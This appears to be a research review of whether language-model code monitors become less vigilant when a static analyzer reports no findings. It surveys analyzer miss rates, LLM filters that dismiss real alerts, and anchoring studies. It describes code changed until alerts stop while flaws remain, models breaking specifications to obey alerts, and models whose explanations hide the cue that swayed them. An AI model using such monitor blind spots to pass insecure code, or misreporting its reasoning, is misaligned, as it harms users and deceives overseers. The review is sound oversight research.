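# Do language-model code monitors relax when a static analyzer finds nothing?

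## What a clean report says, and what anchoring on it would mean

A static analyzer is a program that inspects source code without running it and reports suspected faults. A monitor is a language model that reads code, usually not its own, and judges whether it is unsafe. Some products combine the two. According to *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), CodeRabbit, a tool that reviews proposed changes to software, includes scanner verdicts in its review prompt.

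Suppose a web application lets customers download their invoices. A developer submits a new thirty-line function that takes an invoice number from the request, fetches the matching row from the database and returns the file. The monitor receives the function along with the analyzer's output, which is just the tool's name and the line "0 findings". The function never checks that the invoice belongs to the customer who asked for it, so anyone with an account can read other people's invoices by trying one number after another. A careful reading of the function is enough to notice this flaw. Researchers want to know whether "0 findings" makes the monitor less likely to notice it.

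### How an analyzer arrives at zero findings

An alert is one suspected fault, tied to a rule and a line of code. A clean report is an analyzer report with no alerts. How informative a clean report is depends on what the analyzer's rules can match, which varies a good deal between analyzers.

The simplest analyzers look at syntax. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bandit turns a Python program into a tree of its statements and expressions and runs security checks over the tree. Semgrep compares the code with patterns that follow the syntax of the source language. A syntax rule would flag the invoice function if the developer had pasted the invoice number into the text of the database query, because an attacker could then insert their own commands (SQL injection). The developer passed the number separately, so nothing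 matches. Such rules check only the shape of the code, so one Semgrep rule flags any server set to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, even when the program's specification requires it.

Other analyzers follow control flow, the order in which statements can run. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, built one for C and C++ that analyzes one function at a time. It lists sensitive operations, such as array accesses, divisions and memory releases, and finds the conditions that hold on every path to each one. If a function contains `if (n > 255) return;`, any later line in the same block runs only when `n` is at most 255. The analyzer records whatever the function doesn't guarantee as a "concern", for instance that `n` might be negative. In one of their examples, from the multimedia project gpac, the repaired function returns early when an identifier is below 0 or above 255, and the analyzer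 no longer notes the concern.

Data-flow analysis follows values instead. CodeQL stores a program in a relational database and traces, across functions, whether a value from an untrusted source such as a web request can reach a sensitive operation such as a database query. Someone has to tell the analyzer which sources are untrusted and which operations are sensitive, and it won't trace values from a source that nobody listed. Lunghi and colleagues cite work on FlowDroid, a mature analyzer of this type, in which fixed lists of sources and operations produced both false alarms and missed flaws.

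"0 findings" therefore means that none of the loaded rules matched at the chosen settings, which can filter out some alerts. In their experiments, Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep with a frozen set of 225 rules and kept only errors and warnings. They kept only Bandit alerts of at least medium severity and medium confidence. According to the same paper, pattern rules cannot detect some flaws, including missing authorization checks. The invoice function lacks a permission check that only the application's purpose makes necessary. A tool limited to pattern rules would print "0 findings" for the function with or without that check.

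### Four inputs that look alike

When an analyzer raises alerts, the language model usually triages them by checking each one against the code and discarding the false alarms. A clean report leaves nothing to triage, so the monitor must decide what, if anything, the empty list in its prompt means. This situation is easy to confuse with three others.

| Input | What happened | What follows about the code |
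|---|---|---|
| No report | Nobody gave the monitor any analyzer output | Nothing |
| Clean report | The tool analyzed the code and raised no alert | None of the loaded rules matched |
| Assurance | A tool or a person stated that the code is safe, or that a particular check exists | As much as the source of the statement deserves |
| Empty output after a failure | The tool crashed, never ran, or does not cover the language | Nothing |

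A clean report is usually accurate even when the code is vulnerable. "0 findings" correctly records the analyzer's result on the invoice function, and any mistake lies in what the reader infers from it. Liu and Gao gave their models fabricated assurances that cited a line. One claimed that line 12 checks an index, when line 12 is only a return statement. A monitor can refute that claim by reading line 12, but it can't refute "0 findings" this way because the report contains no claim about any line.

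Shahriar and colleagues tested two wordings. In the first, they told the model that an automated security analysis had marked the code SAFE, which is a plain assurance. In the second, they told it that the code had passed the pre-merge security checks, which is closer to a clean report but still adds an approval that an empty list of findings does not contain. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns inputs like these. It includes no comparison, on the same code, between a production analyzer's empty report and no report.

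A failed run can easily be mistaken for a clean report. Many analyzers write their output in the format defined by OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Errata 01* (2023). A tool that ran and detected nothing must write an empty list of results, while one that failed to start, or failed to begin its analysis, must either omit the list or write "null" in its place. A script that only counts alerts will print zero in both cases. Code that does not parse can also produce an empty report. When Lunghi and colleagues compared methods of repairing insecure programs, they discarded candidate repairs with syntax errors, because an analyzer reports nothing on them and they would have counted as the cleanest programs.

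### How far a clean report should move the estimate

A clean report does carry information, as long as the analyzer flags unsafe code more often than safe code. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Write *U* for "the code is unsafe", *S* for "the code is safe" and *C* for "the report is clean":

$$P(U \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(C \mid U)\,P(U) + P(C \mid S)\,P(S)}$$

Take some invented rates. Of 1,000 changes, 100 are unsafe. The analyzer flags half of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. It then raises alerts on 50 unsafe and 45 safe changes, which leaves 905 clean reports, and 50 of those belong to unsafe code. The chance that a change is unsafe falls from 10% before the report to 50/905, or about 5.5%, after a clean one. (After an alert it rises to 50/95, about 53%.)

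So a monitor should become somewhat less suspicious on seeing "0 findings", by an amount that depends on the analyzer's miss rate. In Lunghi and colleagues' study, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs on one benchmark. If that figure replaces the 50% in the example, the clean report lowers the chance only from 10% to 9.9%, so it is hardly worth including in the prompt.

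Anchoring is a shift of judgment towards information seen first or alongside the question, beyond what that information justifies. In the classic demonstration, which Shahriar and colleagues retell, people saw a randomly generated number and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Those who saw 65 estimated 45%, and those who saw 10 estimated 25%. A random number justifies no shift, so the whole difference was anchoring. Anchoring on a clean report is harder to measure, because part of the shift is justified and has to be separated from the rest.

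As a rough estimate from the invented rates, the clean report should multiply the odds that the code is unsafe by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. A monitor might flag a change whenever it puts the chance of a flaw above 50%. If it put that chance at 90% from reading the code alone, the clean report should lower it to 83%, and the monitor should still flag the change. The report should reverse the decision to flag only if the initial estimate was between 50% and about 66%. A monitor that drops flaws it would otherwise have reported with near certainty is giving the clean report more weight than these rates justify.

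Even that calculation gives the clean report too much weight, because it treats the report and the monitor's own reading as independent evidence. The analyzer used only the code, which the monitor can also read. If the monitor has already noticed the missing permission check, and no analyzer rule covers permission checks, the clean report should not change the monitor's assessment.

The same point applies if we split the unsafe changes by type. Suppose half contain an injection flaw and the other half lack a permission check, and the analyzer catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. It still catches 50% overall, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report is still 5.5%. But the chance of an injection flaw has fallen from 5% to 0.6%, while the chance of a missing permission check has stayed at 5%. A monitor should therefore worry less about injection and as much as before about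 permissions. If it relaxed equally about both, it could get the overall chance right but would worry too much about injection and too little about permissions.

### Automation bias in people

The idea that people become careless when a tool reports no problems is much older than language models. Human-factors researchers in aviation first described automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) quotes the usual definition, the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The literature distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. A clean report would provoke errors of omission.

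Even experts can make many errors of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Lyell and colleagues studied errors of omission by having 120 medical students prescribe medicines in simulated cases, each containing one real prescribing error. With no alert system, the students missed the error in 49.1% of cases. With a system that gave no alert for the error, they missed it in 77.8%, although they had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference. The faulty system also raised one false alarm about a different medicine in every case, which may have drawn attention away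 from the error, so the study doesn't test the effect of silence alone.

The nearest human counterpart to a clean report is an unmarked mammogram in computer-aided breast screening. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied a computer aid that marks suspicious areas of a mammogram. They gave 20 film readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, and chose the cases so that the aid had failed on an unusual number of the cancers. It had left nine of the cancers completely unmarked. On these nine, readers with the aid correctly decided to recall the patient in 21% of their judgments, compared with 46% for a second group of 19 readers who saw the same films without it. Excluding six cancers in the whole set that were probably invisible on film, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33% and 54%. On unmarked healthy cases,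 the readers with the aid did better, with 94% of decisions correct against 88%.

The gap is big, but the two groups were different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they only thought of the second group after seeing the first group's results. Everyone in the first group had also used the aid in an earlier trial. In that trial's case sets, by the paper's counts, between one in twelve and one in four of the unmarked cases was a cancer. In the new set it was one in three, and nobody told the readers. Alberdi and colleagues concede that relying on the absence of marks may be rational, given how many useless marks the aid produces. Some of what looks like carelessness may have been a reasonable habit from the earlier trial that no longer worked in the new set.

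People also get tired and have other films to read. Neither applies to a language model reading thirty lines of code, so the human results are only a reason to run the experiment on models.

### Two ways a clean report could cause misses

Alberdi and colleagues thought some readers may have stopped before they finished searching the film. Others may have seen the abnormality but decided against a recall because the aid had not marked it. A code monitor could fail in similar ways.

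After a clean report, the monitor may become less willing to flag anything. This would be a change in its leaning, meaning its general readiness to call code vulnerable whatever the code contains. Or it may stop searching the part of the code that the report seems to settle. That is a form of deference, which means adopting a supplied claim without checking it against the code. An assurance puts the claim in the prompt, but to defer to a clean report the monitor has to supply the claim itself, such as "the analyzer would have caught an injection here", and then fail to check it.

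The two explanations predict different patterns of error. If the monitor becomes less willing to flag code, then for every type of flaw, both its detection rate (the share of vulnerable code it flags, also called recall) and its false positive rate (the share of safe code it flags) should fall. If it instead stops searching where the report seems to apply, detection should fall only for the flaws the report seems to cover, and only false positives about those flaws should disappear. Detection of other flaws should hold steady, or even improve if the monitor spends the saved effort on them.

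Suppose 50 functions have injection flaws and another 50 have missing permission checks. Without a report, a monitor finds 35 of each, but with a clean report its total drops from 70 to 50. If the monitor has become equally less willing to flag both kinds of flaw, it now finds about 25 of each. If it has stopped looking for injection, it finds 15 injection flaws and still finds 35 missing permission checks. A study that publishes only the total cannot distinguish these cases, which need different remedies. A lower threshold for flagging would help in the first case but do little for code that the monitor never examined.

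Shahriar and colleagues favour the willingness account for the cues they tested, which included stated verdicts but no clean reports. Across 48 combinations of model and cue, the change in false positive rate tracked the change in recall almost one for one, with a slope of 0.994. This fit does little to show whether the models became less willing to flag or stopped looking, because they could hardly tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones to begin with. Half the functions in the test set were vulnerable, and precision, the share of flagged functions that were vulnerable, stayed close to 0.5. A model that flags both kinds of function about equally often will lose flags on both at about the same rate under either explanation.

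They also argue that the shifts must be bias because recall falls even though a reassuring cue does not remove a vulnerability from the code. That doesn't quite follow either. A monitor that correctly lowers its estimate of the chance of a vulnerability after a reassuring report will also miss a few more borderline flaws. To identify bias, we have to compare the size of the fall with the reliability of the cue, and a model given no information about the tool behind the cue has little basis for estimating that reliability.

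Liu and Gao lean towards the explanation that the model abandons its search. In their models' answers, they saw that the model looked for a check when a note claimed it was missing, whereas a note claiming the check was present "ends the search", and the model restated the note as fact and moved on to other operations. They add that their study does not demonstrate this mechanism directly. Their notes also named particular operations, which a clean report never does, so it is unclear what a monitor that anchored on "0 findings" would stop checking. It might stop looking for everything the tool's rules cover, if it knows what they cover, or it might stop checking the whole function.

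The monitor's written reasoning is one way to tell whether a clean report weakened its search for flaws or its willingness to flag them. If the reasoning describes the missing permission check in the invoice function but the verdict is still safe, the monitor found the flaw and was unwilling to flag it. If the reasoning never mentions permissions, but the monitor recognises the flaw at once when asked who is allowed to call the function, it could have found the flaw but did not look for it.

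## Insecure code that static analyzers pass

How far a monitor can reasonably relax after a clean report depends on how much insecure code the analyzer misses. Measuring this requires judging the code's security without the analyzer's help. Lunghi and colleagues did so for several thousand programs in a study of whether language models write safer Python when shown an analyzer's alerts as they write. The study didn't test how monitors respond to clean reports, so its results bear only on how much trust such reports deserve.

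Lunghi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on three benchmarks. SecEvalPlus has 140 programming tasks, with separate tests for whether the program works and whether it is secure. In the 84 BaxBench tasks, the model writes a web server, and the benchmark attacks the running server with exploits. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, and its creators kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a test model's solution. Because this selection would bias those two analyzers' results, the researchers had GPT-5.1 decide whether each RiskyPy program contained an exploitable vulnerability.

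### How much a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw

Between 62% and 87% of the working SecEvalPlus programs failed at least one security test, depending on which model wrote them. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of these insecure programs. If the analyzers flag 5.6% of unsafe changes and 5% of safe ones, a clean report lowers the chance that a change is unsafe only from 10% to 9.9%, as the earlier Bayes' rule example showed.

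The 5% is an assumption, but it is close to the study's figures. Of DeepSeek's 347 working programs, 215 were insecure. The analyzers flagged nine of the insecure programs (4.2%) and three of the 132 secure ones (2.3%), so a clean report lowers the chance that a program is insecure from 62.0% to 61.5%. For both Qwen models, the analyzers flagged secure programs slightly more often than insecure ones, but this could easily be noise because they flagged only one secure program from the smaller model and three from the larger.

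On BaxBench, DeepSeek's applications were slightly more likely to be exploitable when the analyzers found nothing. The analyzers flagged 32% of the exploitable applications and 36% of the others, because the most frequent alert concerns a setting that the task requires. On RiskyPy, a clean report lowered the chance of insecurity from 45.5% to 27% (six of the 22 working programs without an alert). The analyzers flagged 94% of DeepSeek's insecure programs there, but also 86% of its secure ones, and the benchmark's creators had picked the tasks because the rules fire on them.

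Semgrep and Bandit are fairly simple tools. Lunghi and colleagues couldn't use CodeQL because they ran the analyzer after every generated line, and they concede that better data-flow analysis could change their results. CodeQL does better elsewhere, but by very different amounts. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), however, it detected fewer vulnerable samples than Semgrep. Human reviewers found 39% of a set of generated code samples vulnerable, and CodeQL detected 34% of those, compared with 54% for Semgrep. The reviewers checked each sample for only one target type of flaw, so some of the "secure" samples may have had other flaws.

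Detection rates on known vulnerabilities in real software are also low. In *QLCoder* (2025), CodeQL detected 20% of 130 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. The paper's system, which writes a new CodeQL query for each vulnerability, succeeded in 53.4% of attempts. This suggests that many of the misses come from CodeQL's standard queries, not its engine. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) cites an earlier test in which six C analyzers missed 47% to 80% of 192 known vulnerabilities in 27 programs.

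Static analyzers can have high detection rates on synthetic code. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested four analyzers on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them with planted flaws. CodeQL flagged 97.0% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep 90.4%. Joern, which has few default rules for Java, flagged 8.2%.

The table compares some of these results. The last column and some of the flag rates on safe code were calculated from the published figures.

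| Code | Analyzer | Vulnerable code flagged | Safe code flagged | Chance of a vulnerability, before and after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek's programs | Semgrep and Bandit | 4.2% | 2.3% | 62.0% → 61.5% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek's programs | Semgrep and Bandit | 32.4% | 35.7% | 41.0% → 42.2% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek's programs | Semgrep and Bandit | 93.8% | 86.1% | 45.5% → 27.3% |
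| Generated samples with human labels | CodeQL | 34% | 11% | 39% → 32% |
| Generated samples with human labels | Semgrep | 54% | 31% | 39% → 30% |
| OWASP Benchmark | CodeQL | 97.0% | 68.2% | 51.6% → 9.1% |
| OWASP Benchmark | Joern | 8.2% | 7.2% | 51.6% → 51.4% |

On the OWASP programs, "0 findings" should remove most of a reader's suspicion if it comes from CodeQL and almost none if it comes from Joern. A monitor that sees only the tool's name would have to know this already, and would also have to know what kind of code it is reading, because CodeQL's high rate on planted flaws falls to a fifth or a third on the other sets.

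Even these detection rates may be too high, because studies usually count any alert in the vulnerable code as a detection, whether or not it concerns the flaw. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), which tracks analyzers over a decade of C and C++ vulnerabilities, examines 42 Semgrep cases closely. Semgrep raised alerts in nine of them, and seven of those nine counted as true positives, but none of the nine pointed to the flaw that developers repaired. In one case, from the web cache Varnish, Semgrep raised six general warnings about a memory-setting function, while the repair added a length check before a copy in a different file. If a developer had changed the code only to clear those six warnings, Semgrep would have reported nothing and the vulnerability would have remained. The 42 cases were a selection, so zero out of nine should not be treated as a general rate.

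### Why the rules miss these flaws

Static analyzers mostly detect weaknesses that are visible in a few lines of code. According to Lunghi and colleagues, they fail to detect most flaws in logic, authentication, configuration and runtime behavior, as well as missing permission checks like the one in the invoice function. For example, a refund function has a logic flaw if it pays a customer twice for one order when the shop allows only one refund per order. Each statement in the function is ordinary, and the shop's rule may appear nowhere in the code. Runtime flaws depend on what happens when the program runs, such as whether two withdrawals can both pass a balance check before either changes the balance.

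Static analyzers miss some flaws even though all the evidence is in the code. *Broken by Default* (2026) used Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of arithmetic conditions, to prove that 90 AI-generated programs had flaws. Many involve how much memory a program reserves. Suppose a C program reserves room for *n* items of four bytes each and computes the size as a 32-bit number. If *n* is 1,073,741,825, the true product is 4,294,967,300, which is five more than the largest 32-bit number, so the result wraps round to 4. The program reserves four bytes and then writes more than a billion items into them.

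CodeQL flagged none of the 90 programs. Its data-flow queries check whether an untrusted value can reach a sensitive operation, but they don't determine whether a multiplication along the way wraps around. Semgrep flagged two, both because the code also used an unsafe string function. The researchers chose the 90 programs using a method that handles this kind of arithmetic well, so the miss rate of 98% or more doesn't generalize to analyzers overall. It does show that a tool can have queries for integer overflow and still miss a common form of it.

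In other cases the analyzer has no rule for the weakness. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) tried to check generated code for the 25 types of weakness on a widely used list of the most dangerous ones, but found that CodeQL covered only some of them. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* points out that CodeQL also needs code that compiles, which excludes most functions taken out of their projects. If a monitor receives an isolated function with a clean CodeQL report, either CodeQL analyzed the whole project or something went wrong.

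Language models do not depend on fixed rules, so they may find flaws that a static analyzer misses. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) compared three language models with three analyzers on ten C# projects containing 63 vulnerabilities. SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code had F1 scores, which combine detection rate and precision in a number between 0 and 1, of 0.26 to 0.55. GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.75 to 0.80, mainly because they detected more vulnerabilities. The models also raised more false alarms and often gave the wrong line. The projects had at most ten files each, which makes this an easy setting for a language model. In such a setting, though, a monitor that deferred to an analyzer's clean report would be relying on the weaker detector.

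### Alerts that disappear while the program stays insecure

A report can also be clean because a person or model changed the code until the alerts stopped. Lunghi and colleagues studied this. In their Steering method, Semgrep checks the program after each new line. If it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. Another method, Comment, inserts the alert into the code as a comment. They also tested FDSP, an existing method in which the model revises a finished program until the analyzer reports nothing. They tested it separately with Bandit and Semgrep.

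Testing four methods on three models gave 12 comparisons with unguided generation. On RiskyPy, the share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. By GPT-5.1's judgments, the share that worked and were secure rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek, by 11.9 points for Steering and 13.7 for FDSP with Bandit. DeepSeek gained almost as much, 11.0 points, when it criticized and revised its own programs without an analyzer.

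The gap is widest for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B under FDSP with Semgrep. Its working programs without alerts rose from 13 to 34 of the 73 tasks, while its working and secure programs fell from 23 to 20. So at least 14 of the 34 were insecure. Someone who judged FDSP by Semgrep's reports would think it had more than doubled the number of working and secure programs.

GPT-5.1 and human experts are both imperfect judges of security. Two experts labelled the same 50 RiskyPy programs and agreed on only 33, with one calling 30 secure and the other 17. GPT-5.1 agreed with each expert slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Noisy labels make small improvements harder to detect, so there may have been real gains in a few of the ten comparisons where none was found. But in seven of those ten, the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell, which would be surprising if noise were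 hiding a general improvement.

Lunghi and colleagues also recorded the outcome of each alert that interrupted Steering. They call the outcome "Silenced" when the rule no longer fires and the program still works but remains insecure. This happened in 8.5% of cases for the smaller Qwen model, 6.2% for the larger one and 7.9% for DeepSeek. On RiskyPy alone, the rates ranged from 8.6% to 12.1%.

These percentages look small because the total includes many cases in which the alert stayed, the program broke or the unguided version was already secure. A more useful measure includes only cases where the unguided program worked but was insecure, and the guided one worked and no longer triggered the rule. Across the three models, the guided program was still insecure in 57 of these 137 cases (42%). The share was 30% for DeepSeek, 57% for the larger Qwen model and nine out of ten cases for the smaller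 one. The 137 cases are not independent, since they include repeated runs of the same tasks.

Lunghi and colleagues warn against taking "silenced" to mean that the model hid the flaw. They judge whole programs, so a model might properly replace an unsafe XML parser and still get this label because the program has an unrelated weakness elsewhere. The cause makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust the code, because either way the alert is gone and the program is insecure.

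### Following an alert against the specification

On BaxBench, many alerts disappeared because the programs stopped working. The specification tells the model to make its server listen on 0.0.0.0 so that tests can reach it from outside its container, but a Semgrep rule always flags that address. Under Steering, the prompt told the model to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task. The models still removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule fired and the unguided program worked, usually switching to an address that only programs inside the same container can reach. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance and contrast it with human developers, who tend to ignore false alarms.

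The models did not comply with every rule. Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses that the program computes at run time, which many RiskyPy tasks require. DeepSeek's final code still triggered that rule in 53.4% of cases.

Overcompliance is deference to an alert while writing code, so it would be a stretch to use it to predict how a model treats a clean report while judging code. An alert identifies a line and a fault, and in these experiments it also came with a recommendation that GPT-5.2 had written in advance. The model therefore faced two conflicting instructions and usually followed the one closer to the code. A clean report contains no such recommendation. A narrower finding does carry over, which is that telling these models that the specification took priority over the analyzer did not reliably make them act on that priority.

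### Reports that are clean because a language model dismissed the alerts

So far, a clean report has meant that no rule fired, but it can also mean that a language model dismissed the alerts. Such filters can save reviewers time. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied alerts from an in-house analyzer at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where reviewers spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alert. Of the 433 alerts in the data, 328 were false alarms. But if the filter passes on only the alerts it accepts, the next reader cannot tell a file with no alerts from one whose alerts were all dismissed.

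*VULNSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more careful filters. For each alert, the system collects the code that determines whether the reported operation is safe, such as the values that callers pass in. GPT-5.5 then gives reasons for accepting or rejecting the alert, and for each reason it must cite relations in the program, such as which variable a call passes to which parameter. A separate checker looks up these relations, and a reason counts only if every relation it cites holds. The system marks an alert "uncertain" if there is no valid reason either way.

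VulnSAGE kept 85 of 90 real defects and rejected 89 of 97 false alarms. All five missed defects were in real projects, where it kept 35 of 40. It wrongly rejected four of them and was uncertain about the fifth, which a pipeline would also lose if it forwarded only confirmed alerts. The checking step helps, though the numbers are small. In one of the sets, which had 23 real defects, the system rejected one with the step and three without it.

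| Filter | Alerts | Real ones kept | False alarms rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnSAGE | Synthetic test programs | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| VulnSAGE | Real C and C++ projects | 35 of 40 | 42 of 47 |
| LLM4PFA, four models | Tencent | 75–88% of 105 | 94–98% of 328 |
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | OWASP Benchmark | 1,097 of 1,411 | about 94% |
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | Recent C and C++ projects | 27 of 28 | 21 of 22 |
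| OpenHands with GPT-5 | Real Java projects | 6 of 18 | 28 of 30 |

The Tencent figures are for LLM4PFA, the best filter that Du and colleagues tested. It uses a model to work out whether the program can reach the reported fault. They write that companies expect a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, but LLM4PFA kept less than that with every model. A plain prompt asking Claude Opus 4 to reason step by step kept 94% but removed only a quarter of the false alarms.

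The last three rows come from Xiong and Zhang, who gave alerts to agents, meaning language models that can open files and run searches before they answer. The 28 out of 30 in the final row is the "93.3%" that the paper's abstract gives as the best result on real Java projects. By the paper's percentages, the same agent also dismissed 12 of the 18 real vulnerabilities. DeepSeek in the same framework dismissed none, but rejected only 12 of 31 false alarms.

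These samples are tiny, and a model that does well on one kind of code may do poorly on another. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models as filters for CodeQL alerts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.91 on the OWASP Benchmark but 0.37 on alerts from seven open-source projects. On the open-source alerts, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.955 and kept 91% of the real vulnerabilities.

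Filtering an analyzer's alerts makes the remaining alerts much more trustworthy and clean reports somewhat less so. In the example with 1,000 changes and a better analyzer, the analyzer raised alerts on 50 of the 100 unsafe changes and 45 of the 900 safe ones, and a clean report lowered the chance of a flaw from 10% to 5.5%. A filter with the error rates of Xiong and Zhang's best agent on the OWASP Benchmark would keep about 39 of the 50 real alerts and three of the 45 false ones. The share of alerts that are right would rise from 53% to 93%. But 61 unsafe changes would have clean reports instead of 50, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report would rise to 6.4%.

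The average also hides large differences between types of flaw. The agent dismissed only 1.1% of the real SQL injections and 2.4% of the command injections, where it could follow the data from the request to the dangerous operation. It dismissed 77% of the real weak cryptography cases and 84.5% of the weak hashing cases. Xiong and Zhang suggest that it sometimes treated such alerts as advice on good practice, and sometimes assumed protections that did not exist. This filter would usually remove a correct alert about weak hashing, so a monitor that knows the analyzer has a rule for that flaw could reasonably trust a clean report and miss it.

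## How models treat supplied numbers, hints and wrong tool results

Researchers have mostly used tasks unrelated to code to study how much models defer to outside information, rightly or wrongly. They have given models irrelevant numbers, hints about the answer, altered documents and faulty tools. None of these experiments involved a static analyzer, but several gave the model an empty result, the closest equivalent to a clean report outside security research.

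### Irrelevant numbers

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 estimation questions. In 60 of them, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than some number, such as 2,500 for the fjords in Norway, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers usually asked each question 100 times with a high number (the anchor) and 100 times with a low one, and calculated

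$$A = \left|\frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}\right|$$

*A* is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates move as far apart as the anchors. People typically score 0.4 to 0.6. The other 40 questions each came after an irrelevant remark. For example, one prompt included the remark that a slot machine had stopped on 114, followed by a question about what a pelican weighs. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the shift was statistically significant and *A* was above 0.4 or, for questions with an irrelevant remark, if the shift was significant and the average change was more than 20%.

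By this count, the models showed anchoring on 22% to 61% of the questions. The lowest rates were for Qwen3-235B (22%) and DeepSeek-R1 (25%), two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. But GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had a rate of 27%. Huang and colleagues didn't test any model both with and without reasoning, so such a small gap could come from differences in size or training.

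Qwen3-235B showed anchoring on 33% of the higher-or-lower questions and 5% of the slot-machine ones. Unlike a slot-machine number, the number in a higher-or-lower question has some relevance to the answer. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords probably has a reason for picking 2,500, and a model that has no idea of the answer could reasonably move its estimate toward that number. Part of the shift may therefore be justified, and the same complication applies to a clean report.

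Most of the remedies tried on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B failed. The two models started at rates of 35% and 40%. Asking them to think carefully gave 37% and 43%, and asking them to improve their first answer gave 38% and 48%. Background facts about the topic raised Llama's rate to 51% and left Qwen's unchanged. The best remedy was to have the model write down a standard for judging the answer before answering, which lowered Llama's rate to 25% but didn't help Qwen (41%). With 100 questions, differences of two or three points could easily be noise.

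### Where an anchor acts inside a model

Huang and colleagues also studied Llama-3.1-8B with activation patching. This method runs a model on two versions of a prompt, copies internal values from one run into the other at a single place, and measures how far the answer moves. If copying the values at one layer restores the original answer, that layer carried the influence. On ten questions where the model had shown anchoring, the anchor's words mattered only in the layers before the middle of the network.

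Testing every place this way is slow. Attribution patching instead estimates each place's effect by multiplying the difference between the two runs at that place by how sensitive the answer is to small changes there. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used it on four Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave 100 estimation questions nine answer options each, began each prompt with a slot-machine sentence containing an anchor number, and compared it with a control in which a string of X's replaced the number. In the most affected model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low anchors moved the average answer down by 14% of the range of options and high anchors moved it up by 20%. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, both shifts were about 4%.

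Let *m* be the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the anchor's option. An anchor lowers *m*. The researchers ranked the connections between components by estimated importance and kept a set *C* of the top-ranked ones at their values from the control prompt. They gave everything else its values from the anchored prompt. The share of the gap that *C* recovers is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

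where *N* is the whole network and ∅ means keeping nothing. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the gap in the base Qwen model but only 41% in the instruction-tuned Llama. Connections that the researchers found with low anchors also worked for high ones. They carried over less well between versions of a model. When the researchers used the instruction-tuned Qwen's top 5% in the base model, the recovery fell from 92% to 29%. The important connections lay early in the Llama models, which agrees with Huang and colleagues, but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models.

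Results like these show that particular internal values cause the shift in this task. They can't show whether the shift was justified, and nobody has tested whether "0 findings" acts through the same connections. They also provide little evidence about whether a monitor stops searching early, because a model that answers with a single letter doesn't write out a search that could end early.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) studied anchoring from outside the model. It split the prompt into four parts and measured the answer probabilities of six small models under all 16 combinations of those parts. Higher anchor numbers mostly raised the estimates, but the measured contribution of the part containing the anchor did not always rise with them.

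Owusu and colleagues cite an earlier study by two of them in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and gave way when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. A monitor that behaved like this would mostly drop the flaws it was unsure about, and for those flaws a clean report may be a legitimate reason to change the verdict.

### Hints about the answer

Unlike an irrelevant number, a hint points directly to an answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with added cues. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A), and in another, the user suggested an answer. When the cue pointed to a wrong option, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the cue.

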